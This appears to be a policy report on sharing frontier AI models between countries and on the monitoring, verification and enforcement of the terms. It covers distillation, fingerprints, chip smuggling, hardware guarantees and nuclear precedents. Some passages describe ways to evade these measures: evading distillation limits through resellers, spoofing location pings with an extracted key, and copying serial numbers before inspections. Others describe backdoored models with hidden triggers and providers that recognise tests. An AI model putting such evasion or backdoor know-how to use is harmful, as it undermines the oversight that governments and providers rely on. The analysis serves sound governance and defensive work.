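A **licence** gives a model's owner the right to sue over unauthorised copying but does not physically prevent it. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company with assets and a reputation to lose, but does little to deter a criminal or a foreign army. The owner can also withhold later versions from a company that breaks the terms, which gives a company that expects to need those versions a reason to comply. Licences are better suited to restricting onward transfer by companies than by governments, which may not accept a foreign court's judgment.

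**Security requirements** can prevent theft by attackers up to a certain level of skill. For example, a provider could refuse to deliver weights until a recipient reaches security level 3, and reserve its most dangerous models for recipients at higher levels. The rule must cover every site that holds the weights. It also depends on the recipient's honesty, because a government that wants to pass on the weights can bypass its own security.

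**Limits on access** can slow distillation, but resellers weaken them. Alibaba's alleged campaign of April to June averaged about 26 exchanges a day per account:

28,800,000 / (25,000 accounts × 45 days) ≈ 26.

A limit of 50 exchanges a day, like the one Google once set for free use of Gemini, would not have stopped the average account. It would have been more effective at the later peak, when about 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. The operators could presumably have opened more accounts in response.

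Uren thinks the United States is unlikely to shut down this grey market. Chinese customers can pay 70 to 90 per cent less than official prices, partly because resellers exploit free trials and sell records of conversations to AI companies. Some agents travel to poorer countries to recruit people who will pass identity checks in person. Uren believes the American export controls on Anthropic's models in June would probably have prevented distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models.

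Providers can also make each answer less useful for training. *The Distillation Game* found that summaries of a model's reasoning teach a student model less than the full reasoning but still help it, while answers alone are generally less informative. Hiding the reasoning slows distillation but doesn't stop it, and honest users lose a way to check the model's work. The American agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. If a provider wrongly suspects a hospital, the hospital could receive worse advice without knowing it.

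Detection tools identify some distillers by their behaviour. Anthropic looks for signs such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, all aimed at one skill. It detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. By then MiniMax may already have collected many of the answers it wanted, and closing the accounts could not recover them.

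A **model fingerprint** is a hidden feature that lets an owner recognise a copy. The owner might train its model to give strange replies to ten secret prompts. Suppose that an unrelated model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving each reply. The probability that it gives at least three of them is then about

120 × (1/1,000)³ = 0.00000012,

or one in eight million, where 120 is the number of ways to choose three prompts from ten. The owner could therefore recognise a copy even if further training had removed seven of the ten replies. With a different fingerprint for each recipient, it could also learn whose copy had leaked.

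A fingerprint helps an owner identify a copied model but does not prevent copying. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. The leaked copy spread even though it was watermarked. An owner also has to query a suspect model to find the fingerprint, which is impossible if an intelligence service runs the copy on a closed network. Distillation usually fails to transfer this kind of fingerprint, because the student model is trained only on replies to the distiller's questions.

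**Hardware that keeps weights encrypted** is the most effective protection against exact copying. In hosted deployment, it protects the weights from thieves and the recipient's own staff because they are readable only inside the processor. But the provider has to trust the chip's design, and a recipient that houses the machines has plenty of time to look for a flaw. Encryption adds no protection once a provider has handed over the key or published the weights. It also cannot prevent distillation, which trains another model on the original model's answers, because users have to be able to read those answers.

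## What can be monitored

Deterrence depends on the chance of discovering a breach. Either side can break the agreement, so monitoring has to check whether the recipient uses the capability within the terms and whether the provider delivers everything it promised. A recipient's conduct leaves traces in server records, electricity use and chip shipments, but a provider that withholds its best model may leave none that the recipient can access, because the model is stored on the provider's own machines.

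### Usage records and signed statements

Under service access, every request arrives at the provider's servers. The provider can store it, search it for forbidden subjects and look for patterns across accounts. The records show what a user asked, but not why. A bank and a thief may send identical requests when both are looking for flaws in the bank's software. Users can also split a forbidden job into harmless-looking pieces or buy access through a reseller, as in the distillation campaigns. A recipient government may not want a foreign company to read what its ministries ask, but a provider that promises not to look gives up its best evidence.

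In hosted deployment, the provider can rely on attestation, a signed statement from a chip about the software it is running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes how this could work. Secure boot lets the chip start only with approved system software. The chip also holds a private key that its operator cannot read. The approved software logs each job and uses the key to sign a certificate, which might record that a particular model produced a particular answer. The provider can check the signature from abroad. Open-source software can already produce a limited version of these certificates.

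The chip itself is the weak point. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

After a weight transfer, the recipient's machines send the provider no records. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on only a few. Inspectors who look for large clusters might therefore discover that a recipient is training a new model but miss a small office using the shared model for a forbidden purpose.

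### Four claims and six layers

Baker and colleagues concentrate on what inspectors could learn about large-scale work, by which they mean thousands of advanced chips running for months. A country would first declare its large clusters and what it does with them. Inspectors would then have to confirm four claims:

1. The declared work took place as described.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
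4. The country has no hidden clusters.

A country that wants to cheat will violate the claim that inspectors are worst at checking. If inspectors had a 90, 80 and 70 per cent chance of catching violations of the first three claims, but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster, the country would hide a cluster, and the whole system would be only 20 per cent effective.

The same paper proposes six layers of verification. Each could in principle cover all four claims, so verification could still work if one layer failed.

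| Layer | How it works | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Versions exist but are probably hackable; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware next to the chips |
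| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs, while trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work | Could be added to existing chips, but technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees meet inspectors regularly and can report violations safely | Ready to use; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Simple and familiar; effectiveness unclear |
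| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use; other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Rerunning the work is possible because a developer can save the state of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors pick a stretch at random, start from the saved state, repeat the training on their own chips and compare the results. Suppose a country has falsified 5 per cent of the stretches. If inspectors rerun 60 of them, the chance that they hit at least one false stretch is

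1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

A skilled forger might produce false records that pass this test, so inspectors would need further checks.

Reruns cannot reveal work that the country never declared. To detect it, inspectors would use compute accounting, which compares the work a cluster could have done with the work its owner declared. If the chips use more electricity than the declared jobs need, something else is running. Data on electricity use is less helpful for finding hidden sites, because factories use a lot of electricity too. Scher and colleagues would combine this data with supply-chain records, tips from whistleblowers and challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspect sites).

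Compute accounting is also imprecise. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips provides 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the sensors have a 5 per cent margin of error, the owner could hide about 1.08 million chip-hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is enough for a training run of

1,080,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is over the limit of 10²⁴ in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. The same error would matter little under an agreement that set its limit at 10²⁷.

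Whistleblowers are most useful when a violation needs many people. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model names 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. For a team of 20, it would be 18 per cent. The real chance could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal people for a secret project and watch them. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of engineers a project needs, which would leave fewer people to report a violation.

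They conclude that the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. The three technical layers can probably be circumvented until research and infrastructure improve substantially, so an agreement signed soon would have to depend mainly on employees and spies.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious technical proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It places a small "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure. The processor checks what the AI chip does and signs claims about it that other countries can verify. It can also guarantee the chip's future behaviour by blocking forbidden jobs. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device disables itself.

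Rivals would have to trust the same device. *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests three ways to build that trust. Countries could review an existing design together, develop a new one together, or each supply part of the device. In the last case, an American and a Chinese processor might both check every job, and the device would lock if their results differed. Neither country could then use a secret flaw in its own processor to cheat. Aarne and Petrie think the idea would still be viable if the cost of security rose from perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost.

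The factories would need monitoring too. Inspectors would watch production, send processors to randomly chosen testing centres, and take a small sample of finished devices apart. If they sample a fraction *p* of all devices and an attacker has tampered with *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Sampling one device in 1,000 gives a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one compromised device if there are 1,000 of them, and a more than 99 per cent chance if there are 5,000. A country that wanted to train a large model in secret would need to tamper with many devices, so sampling could deter it. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a model's weights may take only one compromised device, and sampling at this rate would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it.

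Aarne and Petrie expect the first flexHEGs to be improvised and not secure enough for long-term international use. Existing commercial security designs have similar limits, because manufacturers hurry to release new chips and customers cannot easily judge how secure those chips are. Aarne and Petrie think countries could expand a basic version fairly quickly and reach very high assurance given enough time. Chips already in use would not have the device, so governments would still need to register them and prevent stockpiling.

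### What smuggling shows about finding chips

The claim that a country has no hidden clusters is probably the hardest to check today. The best evidence comes from export controls, which the US government has used since 2022 to try to keep the most advanced American AI chips out of China.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many chips got through to China, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same computing power). Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000 by the end of 2025. To estimate the rest, the analysis uses two methods. One starts from cases in which chips left legal supply chains, and the other from the number of sellers in China and how much each sells. The methods give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, and a combined estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total compute, with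 a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling investigators discover. Epoch AI's median guess is 25 per cent, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. At 25 per cent, a smuggler's loss when caught must be more than four times its gain to deter it. Many of the discoveries came too late to stop the shipments. Epoch AI observes that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals.

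Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in matching exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it does not show who moved them. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace likely routes through university purchases and South-East Asian ports. American officials have also hidden location trackers in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

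Counting chips on site can help show whether any are missing. The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China or been somewhere Nvidia did not look. By December 2026 Nvidia said it had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department was also investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

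At that hearing, on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, and said that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that Huang did not provide the most important fact, the number of chips diverted. If neither the manufacturer nor the US government can say how many chips are missing, an international inspector with less access will struggle to rule out a hidden cluster.

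Announced inspections are easy to defeat. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Allen cited an investigation by the news site The Information. It found that smugglers who knew an inspector was coming had copied the serial numbers of missing servers onto other machines. Surprise visits would leave less time for this, and serial numbers that are difficult to copy would make it harder.

### Measuring where a chip is

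Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five kinds of location check: visits, machines sent in by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They found that only physical inspections and ping-based verification were accurate, secure, repeatable and verifiable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of the researchers in *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

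A ping is a message that a trusted server sends to the chip, which signs it and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the signed message back within four milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away, since the message has to travel both ways. A reply from Beijing, some 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. However, the test only locates the key that signs the message, so a smuggler who managed to extract the key could leave it on a cheap computer in Singapore and take the chip to Beijing.

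In late 2026 Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to use some form of location check. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the mandates "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could check chips' locations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the March version for making inspections optional, requiring them only to be "periodic", and giving the government up to a year to impose the rules. Periodic inspections would be vulnerable to the serial-number trick.

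Even a complete record of where chips are would not show who is using them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might serve an American company's local customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. In his opening statement to the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott raised reports of such remote use in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In November the US government had prohibited China from renting large quantities of chips that it may not buy. To detect violations of that rule, officials need the cloud companies' customer records, because a chip does not move when a Chinese developer rents it.

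### Checking what the provider delivers

A provider can hold back a stronger model, weaken the one it shares, or hide a backdoor in it. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the model receives a secret trigger.

Baker and colleagues distinguish between a promise to share a particular model and a promise to share one's best models. To check the first, the recipient needs evidence that the answers it receives come from that model. Checking the second also requires evidence that the provider has nothing better, which means accounting for every model the provider has trained, including unannounced ones.

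Providers have reasons to withhold some capabilities. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the American research institute CNAS, advises the United States to keep frontier AI training at home and with its closest allies while offering other partners "subfrontier" computing power. Providers may also withhold a model for safety, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos Preview from general release. A recipient that learns of an unreleased model cannot easily tell whether the provider is withholding it for safety or to protect its lead.

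**Evaluations**, which are standard tests of a model's abilities, can reveal that a provider has delivered a weaker model than it promised. Suppose the provider promises a model that answers 80 per cent of a set of difficult questions correctly, but delivers one that answers 75 per cent. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance would usually move the score by only about 1.3 percentage points either way, so it would be unlikely to explain a five-point shortfall.

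Under service access, however, the provider can swap models at any time. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider might recognise a test from its wording or the tester's internet address and answer it with the better model. The recipient can make this harder by mixing test questions with ordinary requests. It can also buy accounts in the provider country and compare the answers to check whether foreign customers get worse service than domestic ones. Neither method would find a model that the company uses only internally.

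Recipients that hold the weights can test the model for as long as they like, because the file does not change. They can also compute a short code from the file and compare it with the codes of other recipients. If the codes match, they all received the same model. This makes it hard to give one country a weaker version, particularly after an open release.

Ordinary tests are much worse at finding backdoors. Researchers have built models that pass ordinary safety tests but misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possibilities, so a recipient that tried a billion at random would have roughly a one in six billion chance of finding it. Examining the weights may give other clues, but nobody can yet prove that a large model contains no backdoor.

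**Compute accounting** could help expose a secret model, since training one usually requires a large cluster for months. The recipient would have to monitor all the provider's large clusters, not only those that serve the recipient's requests. The number of operations used in training is also only a rough guide to a model's ability, because training keeps getting more efficient, by a factor of up to 60 a year in estimates Barnett cites. A provider could therefore hide a better model in a training run that looks too small to matter, or improve a shared model with a little extra training and keep the result to itself. It could also have finished its best model before the monitoring began, in which case the stored model file may be the only evidence left.

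Any agreement would also have to define when a model must be shared. Developers usually have a partly trained successor that may already be better than the model they sell, so a duty to share "the best model" would invite disputes about which model that is. A duty to share each model within 60 days of its first use inside the company would give inspectors a date to check.

**Embedded assessors**, outside examiners who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could look for that first use. They could read internal test results, see which models the engineers use for their own work and compare those models with the shared one. A company would find it difficult to hide a model that hundreds of its staff use every day, but could more easily hide one that a small team uses or that runs in a government building the assessor may not enter. An assessor in one company also learns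 little about its competitors, though the provider country may have promised the best model that any of its companies makes.

Most governments are far from having such access. Chatham House, a British research institute, says regulators mostly rely on what developers report about themselves or agree to show. It also says Britain's initial two-year budget of £100 million for its AI Safety Institute was less than major private laboratories spend in a week. A small recipient country would have even less money to find out which capabilities it is not receiving.

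### Inspection without disclosure

Giving inspectors more access also gives them more opportunity to steal. Testing a model's weights exposes the developer's most valuable asset, and visiting a data centre may help an enemy to attack it. Chatham House concludes that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its own industry through international agreements. It considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both countries at present because of these positions.

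An inspector can check a model without being given a copy of it. One method uses Confidential Computing, the hardware protection behind hosted deployment. The developer supplies an encrypted model and the inspector supplies encrypted tests. A program that both have examined runs the tests inside protected hardware and releases only the results. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this method with Anthropic and OpenMined. However, the chips may have the security flaws already described.

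Another method is a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspector provides and operates the machines, so it can trust the results. The country under inspection controls the room around them and limits what leaves. If the inspector runs 10,000 tests and takes away one bit (pass or fail) for each, it leaves with 10,000 bits. A one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits, so the inspector could not smuggle out a useful part of it this way.

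The two sides would still disagree about the tests. A developer can prepare its model to pass tests it sees in advance, but it may worry about what unseen tests are designed to extract. The results are also sensitive, because a rival that learns how well a model breaks into computers gains information of military value, even without access to the model's weights.

Military sites are harder to monitor. Barnett notes that governments may refuse to include secret data centres in any tracking system, and that an honest government then has no way to prove that nothing is hidden there. Inspectors could limit their questions to the number of chips or the power supply. Governments sometimes accept that kind of disclosure to an enemy, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

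Chatham House is probably right for now, because the methods that protect secrets are still unproven. Whether better technology would overcome China's objection depends on the reason for it. If Beijing's main concern is theft, a trusted cluster could address most of it, but if Beijing does not want foreigners to learn how advanced its models are, it would reject any useful inspection.

### How likely each breach is to be discovered

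The table grades the chance that the other side would discover each of four breaches in time to act, under each arrangement. "High" means that it probably would, "medium" that it might, and "low" that it probably would not. Secret training means that a recipient or part-owner trains a forbidden model on its own chips. The grades assume current technology and no separate agreement on inspecting chips. Inspections could raise the chance of discovering a large secret training run to medium under any arrangement.

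| Arrangement | Forbidden use | Onward copying | Secret training | Withheld models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service access | High for heavy use: the provider can examine every request, though small or disguised jobs may escape | Medium: users have no weights to pass on, and large-scale distillation leaves patterns in the records | Low: the provider's records do not cover the recipient's own chips | Low: the recipient can test only the model it is offered |
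| Hosted deployment | Medium: the machines can log requests, but the recipient may insist on privacy | Medium: seals and attestation expose crude tampering, but skilled attackers may defeat them | Low: attestation covers only the provider's machines | Low: attestation identifies the model delivered, not the ones kept back |
| Weight transfer | Low: the recipient can run the model privately on a few chips | Low: copying leaves the original unchanged, and a fingerprint helps only if the copy surfaces | Low: the recipient can adapt the model on a small cluster | Low: tests of the delivered file reveal nothing about other models |
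| Open release | Low: the developer does not know who runs the model | Not a breach: anyone may copy the weights | Low: anyone can build on the weights unobserved | Low: all countries can confirm that they have the same file, but not that it is the best |
| Joint ownership | Medium if the joint body runs the model, because staff from several countries can check its records; low if members hold copies | Medium at one shared site; low if members hold copies | Low: joint staff see the project's clusters, not national ones | Medium for the project's own models, because the owners' engineers help to train them; low for a member's separate programme |

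## Enforcing the terms on recipient countries

A provider gains little from discovering a breach if it has nothing left to withdraw from the recipient. Researchers have studied detection more than punishment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, describes many ways to detect violations but leaves enforcement out of its scope.

### Five remedies

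A provider country can slow or cut a recipient's access, refuse it later models, withhold chips, impose trade penalties, or disable hardware it controls inside the recipient's territory. The sharing arrangement determines which of these options remain available.

| Remedy | Service access | Hosted deployment | Weight transfer | Open release | Joint ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or cut access | Yes | Yes, unless the site is disconnected | No | No | If the joint body runs the model |
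| Refuse later models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by refusing everyone | If the charter allows it |
| Withhold chips | Yes, with little effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the member makes its own |
| Trade penalties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disable hosted hardware | Not applicable | Yes | No | No | If the other owners share control of it |

Cutting access is the fastest remedy. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic disabled its two newest models on the evening the US order arrived, but kept its less powerful Claude models available. A provider can therefore punish in steps. It might halve a country's quota for a month over a late report, move the country to an older model for a more serious breach, and cut it off completely only for an attempt to steal model weights. It can also close a defence ministry's accounts while leaving hospitals' accounts open.

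The provider can similarly disable hosted hardware if the machines need regular permission to run, by no longer sending that permission. The recipient could seize the machines, but it would still have to break the encryption to get the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that chips that can only verify what they are doing, and cannot block it, give states no new coercive power.

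Neither remedy is available once a recipient holds the weights. Partners may still ask for copies, since running a model at several sites can make it faster and more efficient to use, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

A provider's ability to withhold chips or restrict trade depends on its economic power rather than on how it shared the model. A chip embargo hurts a country that runs models in its own data centres but hardly affects one that uses the provider's data centres. It also affects only future deliveries. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) recommends renting out chips instead of selling them, because a cloud company can vet its customers and stop forbidden computing jobs.

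Trade penalties are the only remedy fully available under all five arrangements, but they also harm the provider's own importers and exporters. A country with a small market might have too little trade to threaten.

### The promise of later models as a bond

A recipient country that wants the provider's future models risks losing access to them if it breaks the terms. This risk is similar to a bond, which is money a company forfeits if it breaks a contract, although the recipient has paid no deposit. How much the recipient stands to lose depends on what it would keep after losing access.

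Let *A* be the value of continued access to the provider's models, and *K* the value of the ageing copy that the recipient would still have if the provider refused it new ones. Let *m* be the extra gain from breaking the terms, and *p* the chance that the provider finds out. A recipient that complies gets *A*. One that breaks the terms gets *m* for certain, then keeps its access with probability 1 − *p* and falls back on its old copy with probability *p*. It expects

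*m* + (1 − *p*)*A* + *pK*.

Complying is better when *A* is larger than this amount, which means that

*m* < *p*(*A* − *K*).

The right-hand side is the size of the bond. As an illustration, suppose that access is worth 10 a year and that the recipient values each year at 0.8 of the year before. Access for the indefinite future is then worth

*A* = 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50.

If a copy loses 60 per cent of its value each year, it is worth 10 in the first year, 4 in the second and 1.6 in the third. With the same discount for later years,

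*K* = 10 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 14.7.

If the copy loses only 10 per cent a year, *K* is about 35.7. With *p* at 0.5 and *m* at 10, the two cases come out differently:

| | Copy loses 60% a year | Copy loses 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of continued access, *A* | 50 | 50 |
| Value of the ageing copy, *K* | 14.7 | 35.7 |
| Bond, *p*(*A* − *K*) | 17.6 | 7.1 |
| Does the recipient comply when *m* is 10? | Yes | No |
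| Chance of detection needed for compliance | 28% | 70% |

Assuming a 50 per cent chance of detection is optimistic for weight transfer, because the provider has no usage records. If the chance were 20 per cent, even the bond on the fast-ageing copy would be only about 7.1, and the recipient would break the terms.

The bond is larger under service access. A recipient without a copy or an alternative model has a *K* of zero, so the bond is 0.5 × 50 = 25. Under open release there is no bond, because a country that breaks the licence can still download the next version.

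Impatient governments are harder to deter. If a government values each year half as much as the one before, perhaps because it is fighting a war or expects to lose office, *A* falls to 20 and *K* to 12.5 in the fast-ageing case. The bond is then about 3.8.

### How fast a copy loses its value

In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how quickly models become obsolete on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. A typical frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96 per cent in a year. Newer models from competitors took about four-fifths of the lost share.

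The fall in share overstates the loss of value, because the whole market was growing about twelvefold a year. A typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned about as much on the platform as before. Relative to leading developers' revenue, which grew more slowly than the market, its earnings would have fallen by 67 to 78 per cent, which is closer to the fast-ageing case.

The rate also depends on what the model is used for. A frontier model's share of programming work halved in nine weeks and its share of role-play in about seven months, while its share of translation did not decline. A country that wants AI mainly for programming would therefore lose much more from an interruption in new models than one that wants to translate school textbooks.

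But sales figures are only a rough guide to a copy's value to a country. Zhang and colleagues note that a model's weights do not wear out. A clinic's copy will diagnose patients as well next year as it does today, even if every software company has moved to a newer model. The clinic's incentive to keep to the terms comes from the improvements it would miss if it broke them.

Suppose the copy is worth 10 every year, so that *K* is 50, while access to the newest model is worth 10 now and rises by *g* each year. With the same discount, *A* is 50 + 20*g*, and at a 50 per cent chance of detection the bond is

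0.5 × 20*g* = 10*g*.

The bond is 20 if the value of access grows by 2 a year, and zero if progress stops. Epoch AI finds that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. If the value of access grew in proportion to the index, a return to the slower pace would reduce the bond to about 8.6. A recipient that stood to gain 10 from a breach would then have reason to commit it, even though the agreement was unchanged.

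A known end date has a similar effect. If a provider announces that it will share three more models and then stop, the recipient has less to lose after each delivery, and nothing to lose after the last. A provider that wants to keep its leverage should leave the end date open.

The bond could also fail if a single model is decisive. If breaking the terms would win the recipient a war worth 100, threatening to withdraw access worth 50 would not deter it, even if detection were certain. The bond could similarly fail if the model can design its own successors and the recipient has enough chips for it to do so. The copy would then gain value over time, and *K* could equal or exceed *A*. For either kind of model, the provider has to prevent a breach by keeping the weights or refusing to share.

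### Atoms for Peace and India's test

Countries have long shared nuclear technology, which has both civilian and military uses. After President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, the United States and other suppliers provided research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries that promised to use them peacefully.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned this practice into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. A country that built a bomb would risk losing access to that exchange.

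India never joined the treaty, but it had made similar promises to its suppliers. In 1956 Canada agreed to provide a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water, which the reactor needed to operate. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. The deal was older than the IAEA and included no inspections. India built its own plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from CIRUS. The Indian government called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its promise.

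Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended it in 1976. The United States kept supplying fuel to India's Tarapur power station for several years. In 1978 Congress required recipients to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, and France took over the fuel supply in 1982. Seven supplier countries began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common export conditions. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and since 1992 its members have generally required inspections of all a recipient's nuclear facilities. In 2008, after lobbying by the United States, they exempted India from this rule.

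The threat to India was weak by the bond measure because *K* was close to *A*. CIRUS ran until 2010, 36 years after the test. Indian engineers had learned to operate reactors, and they finished a power reactor that Canada had left incomplete. The plutonium barely decayed, since its main isotope has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Losing Canadian help delayed India's power programme, but India kept the reactor, skills and plutonium it already had.

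The same kind of pressure worked better on South Korea. In 1975 and 1976 the United States and Canada pressed it to cancel the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. South Korea depended on both countries for reactors and finance, and on the United States for military protection, so it cancelled the purchase. The suppliers acted before South Korea had the plant, when it still needed most of what they could withhold.

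A copy of an AI model probably becomes outdated much faster than a reactor, so the promise of later models could deter a recipient from breaking the terms more effectively than the promise of nuclear help deterred India. But disputes like the one over the word "peaceful" are likely to recur. A recipient that promises to use a model only for "defensive" cybersecurity could test attacks on foreign networks and call it research, unless the agreement defines which uses it forbids.

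The nuclear system also separates inspection from punishment. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, explain that the IAEA can only report a violation to its members and the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. After Syria used chemical weapons and obstructed inspections, the penalty under the chemical weapons treaty was the suspension of some of its membership rights.

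Iran shows what happens when penalties no longer depend on conduct. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and after years of sanctions Iran accepted limits on the programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the deal at first but reduced its compliance as the sanctions intensified. In the bond calculation, a recipient that expects to lose access whatever it does has no reason to give up *m*.

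### Counting plutonium, files and chips

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage that AI inspectors lack. Plutonium is a physical material, so a country that diverts some of it has less left at the declared site. Inspectors compare what should be there with what they find:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, it should have 110. If inspectors find only 102, 8 kilograms are missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a first bomb. Measurement errors complicate this accounting at large plants, but the method still works because nobody can duplicate plutonium.

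Inspectors cannot detect secret copying of model weights by comparing opening and closing stocks. A recipient that starts with one copy and secretly makes another can still show inspectors one copy, so the stocks appear to match. A recipient also cannot prove that it has given up a model in the way that South Africa proved it had given up its nuclear weapons, by opening its records and materials to the IAEA in the early 1990s.

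Chips are a better parallel to nuclear material. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote earlier research that calls compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". If a recipient moves 1,000 chips to a secret site, a count at the declared site will be 1,000 short. Few factories can make advanced chips, so suppliers can also refuse to replace them. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe compares the role of chips to that of highly enriched uranium in nuclear agreements, but warns that chips have far more harmless uses. A chip embargo can therefore shut down hospitals' AI services as well as a forbidden project.

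Chips also differ from reactor fuel because a recipient does not use them up. A power station needs new fuel every year or two, so its supplier gets frequent chances to refuse (the next section covers fuel supply guarantees, which protect the recipient). The companies that Zhang and colleagues examined write off their servers over five to six years, which is equivalent to the servers losing about a quarter of their value each year. If access to the newest chips is also worth 10 a year, *K* is 10 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = 25 and the bond is 12.5, less than the 17.6 for a fast-ageing model. Subscription access is more like fuel than chips are, since the recipient needs a new answer for each question.

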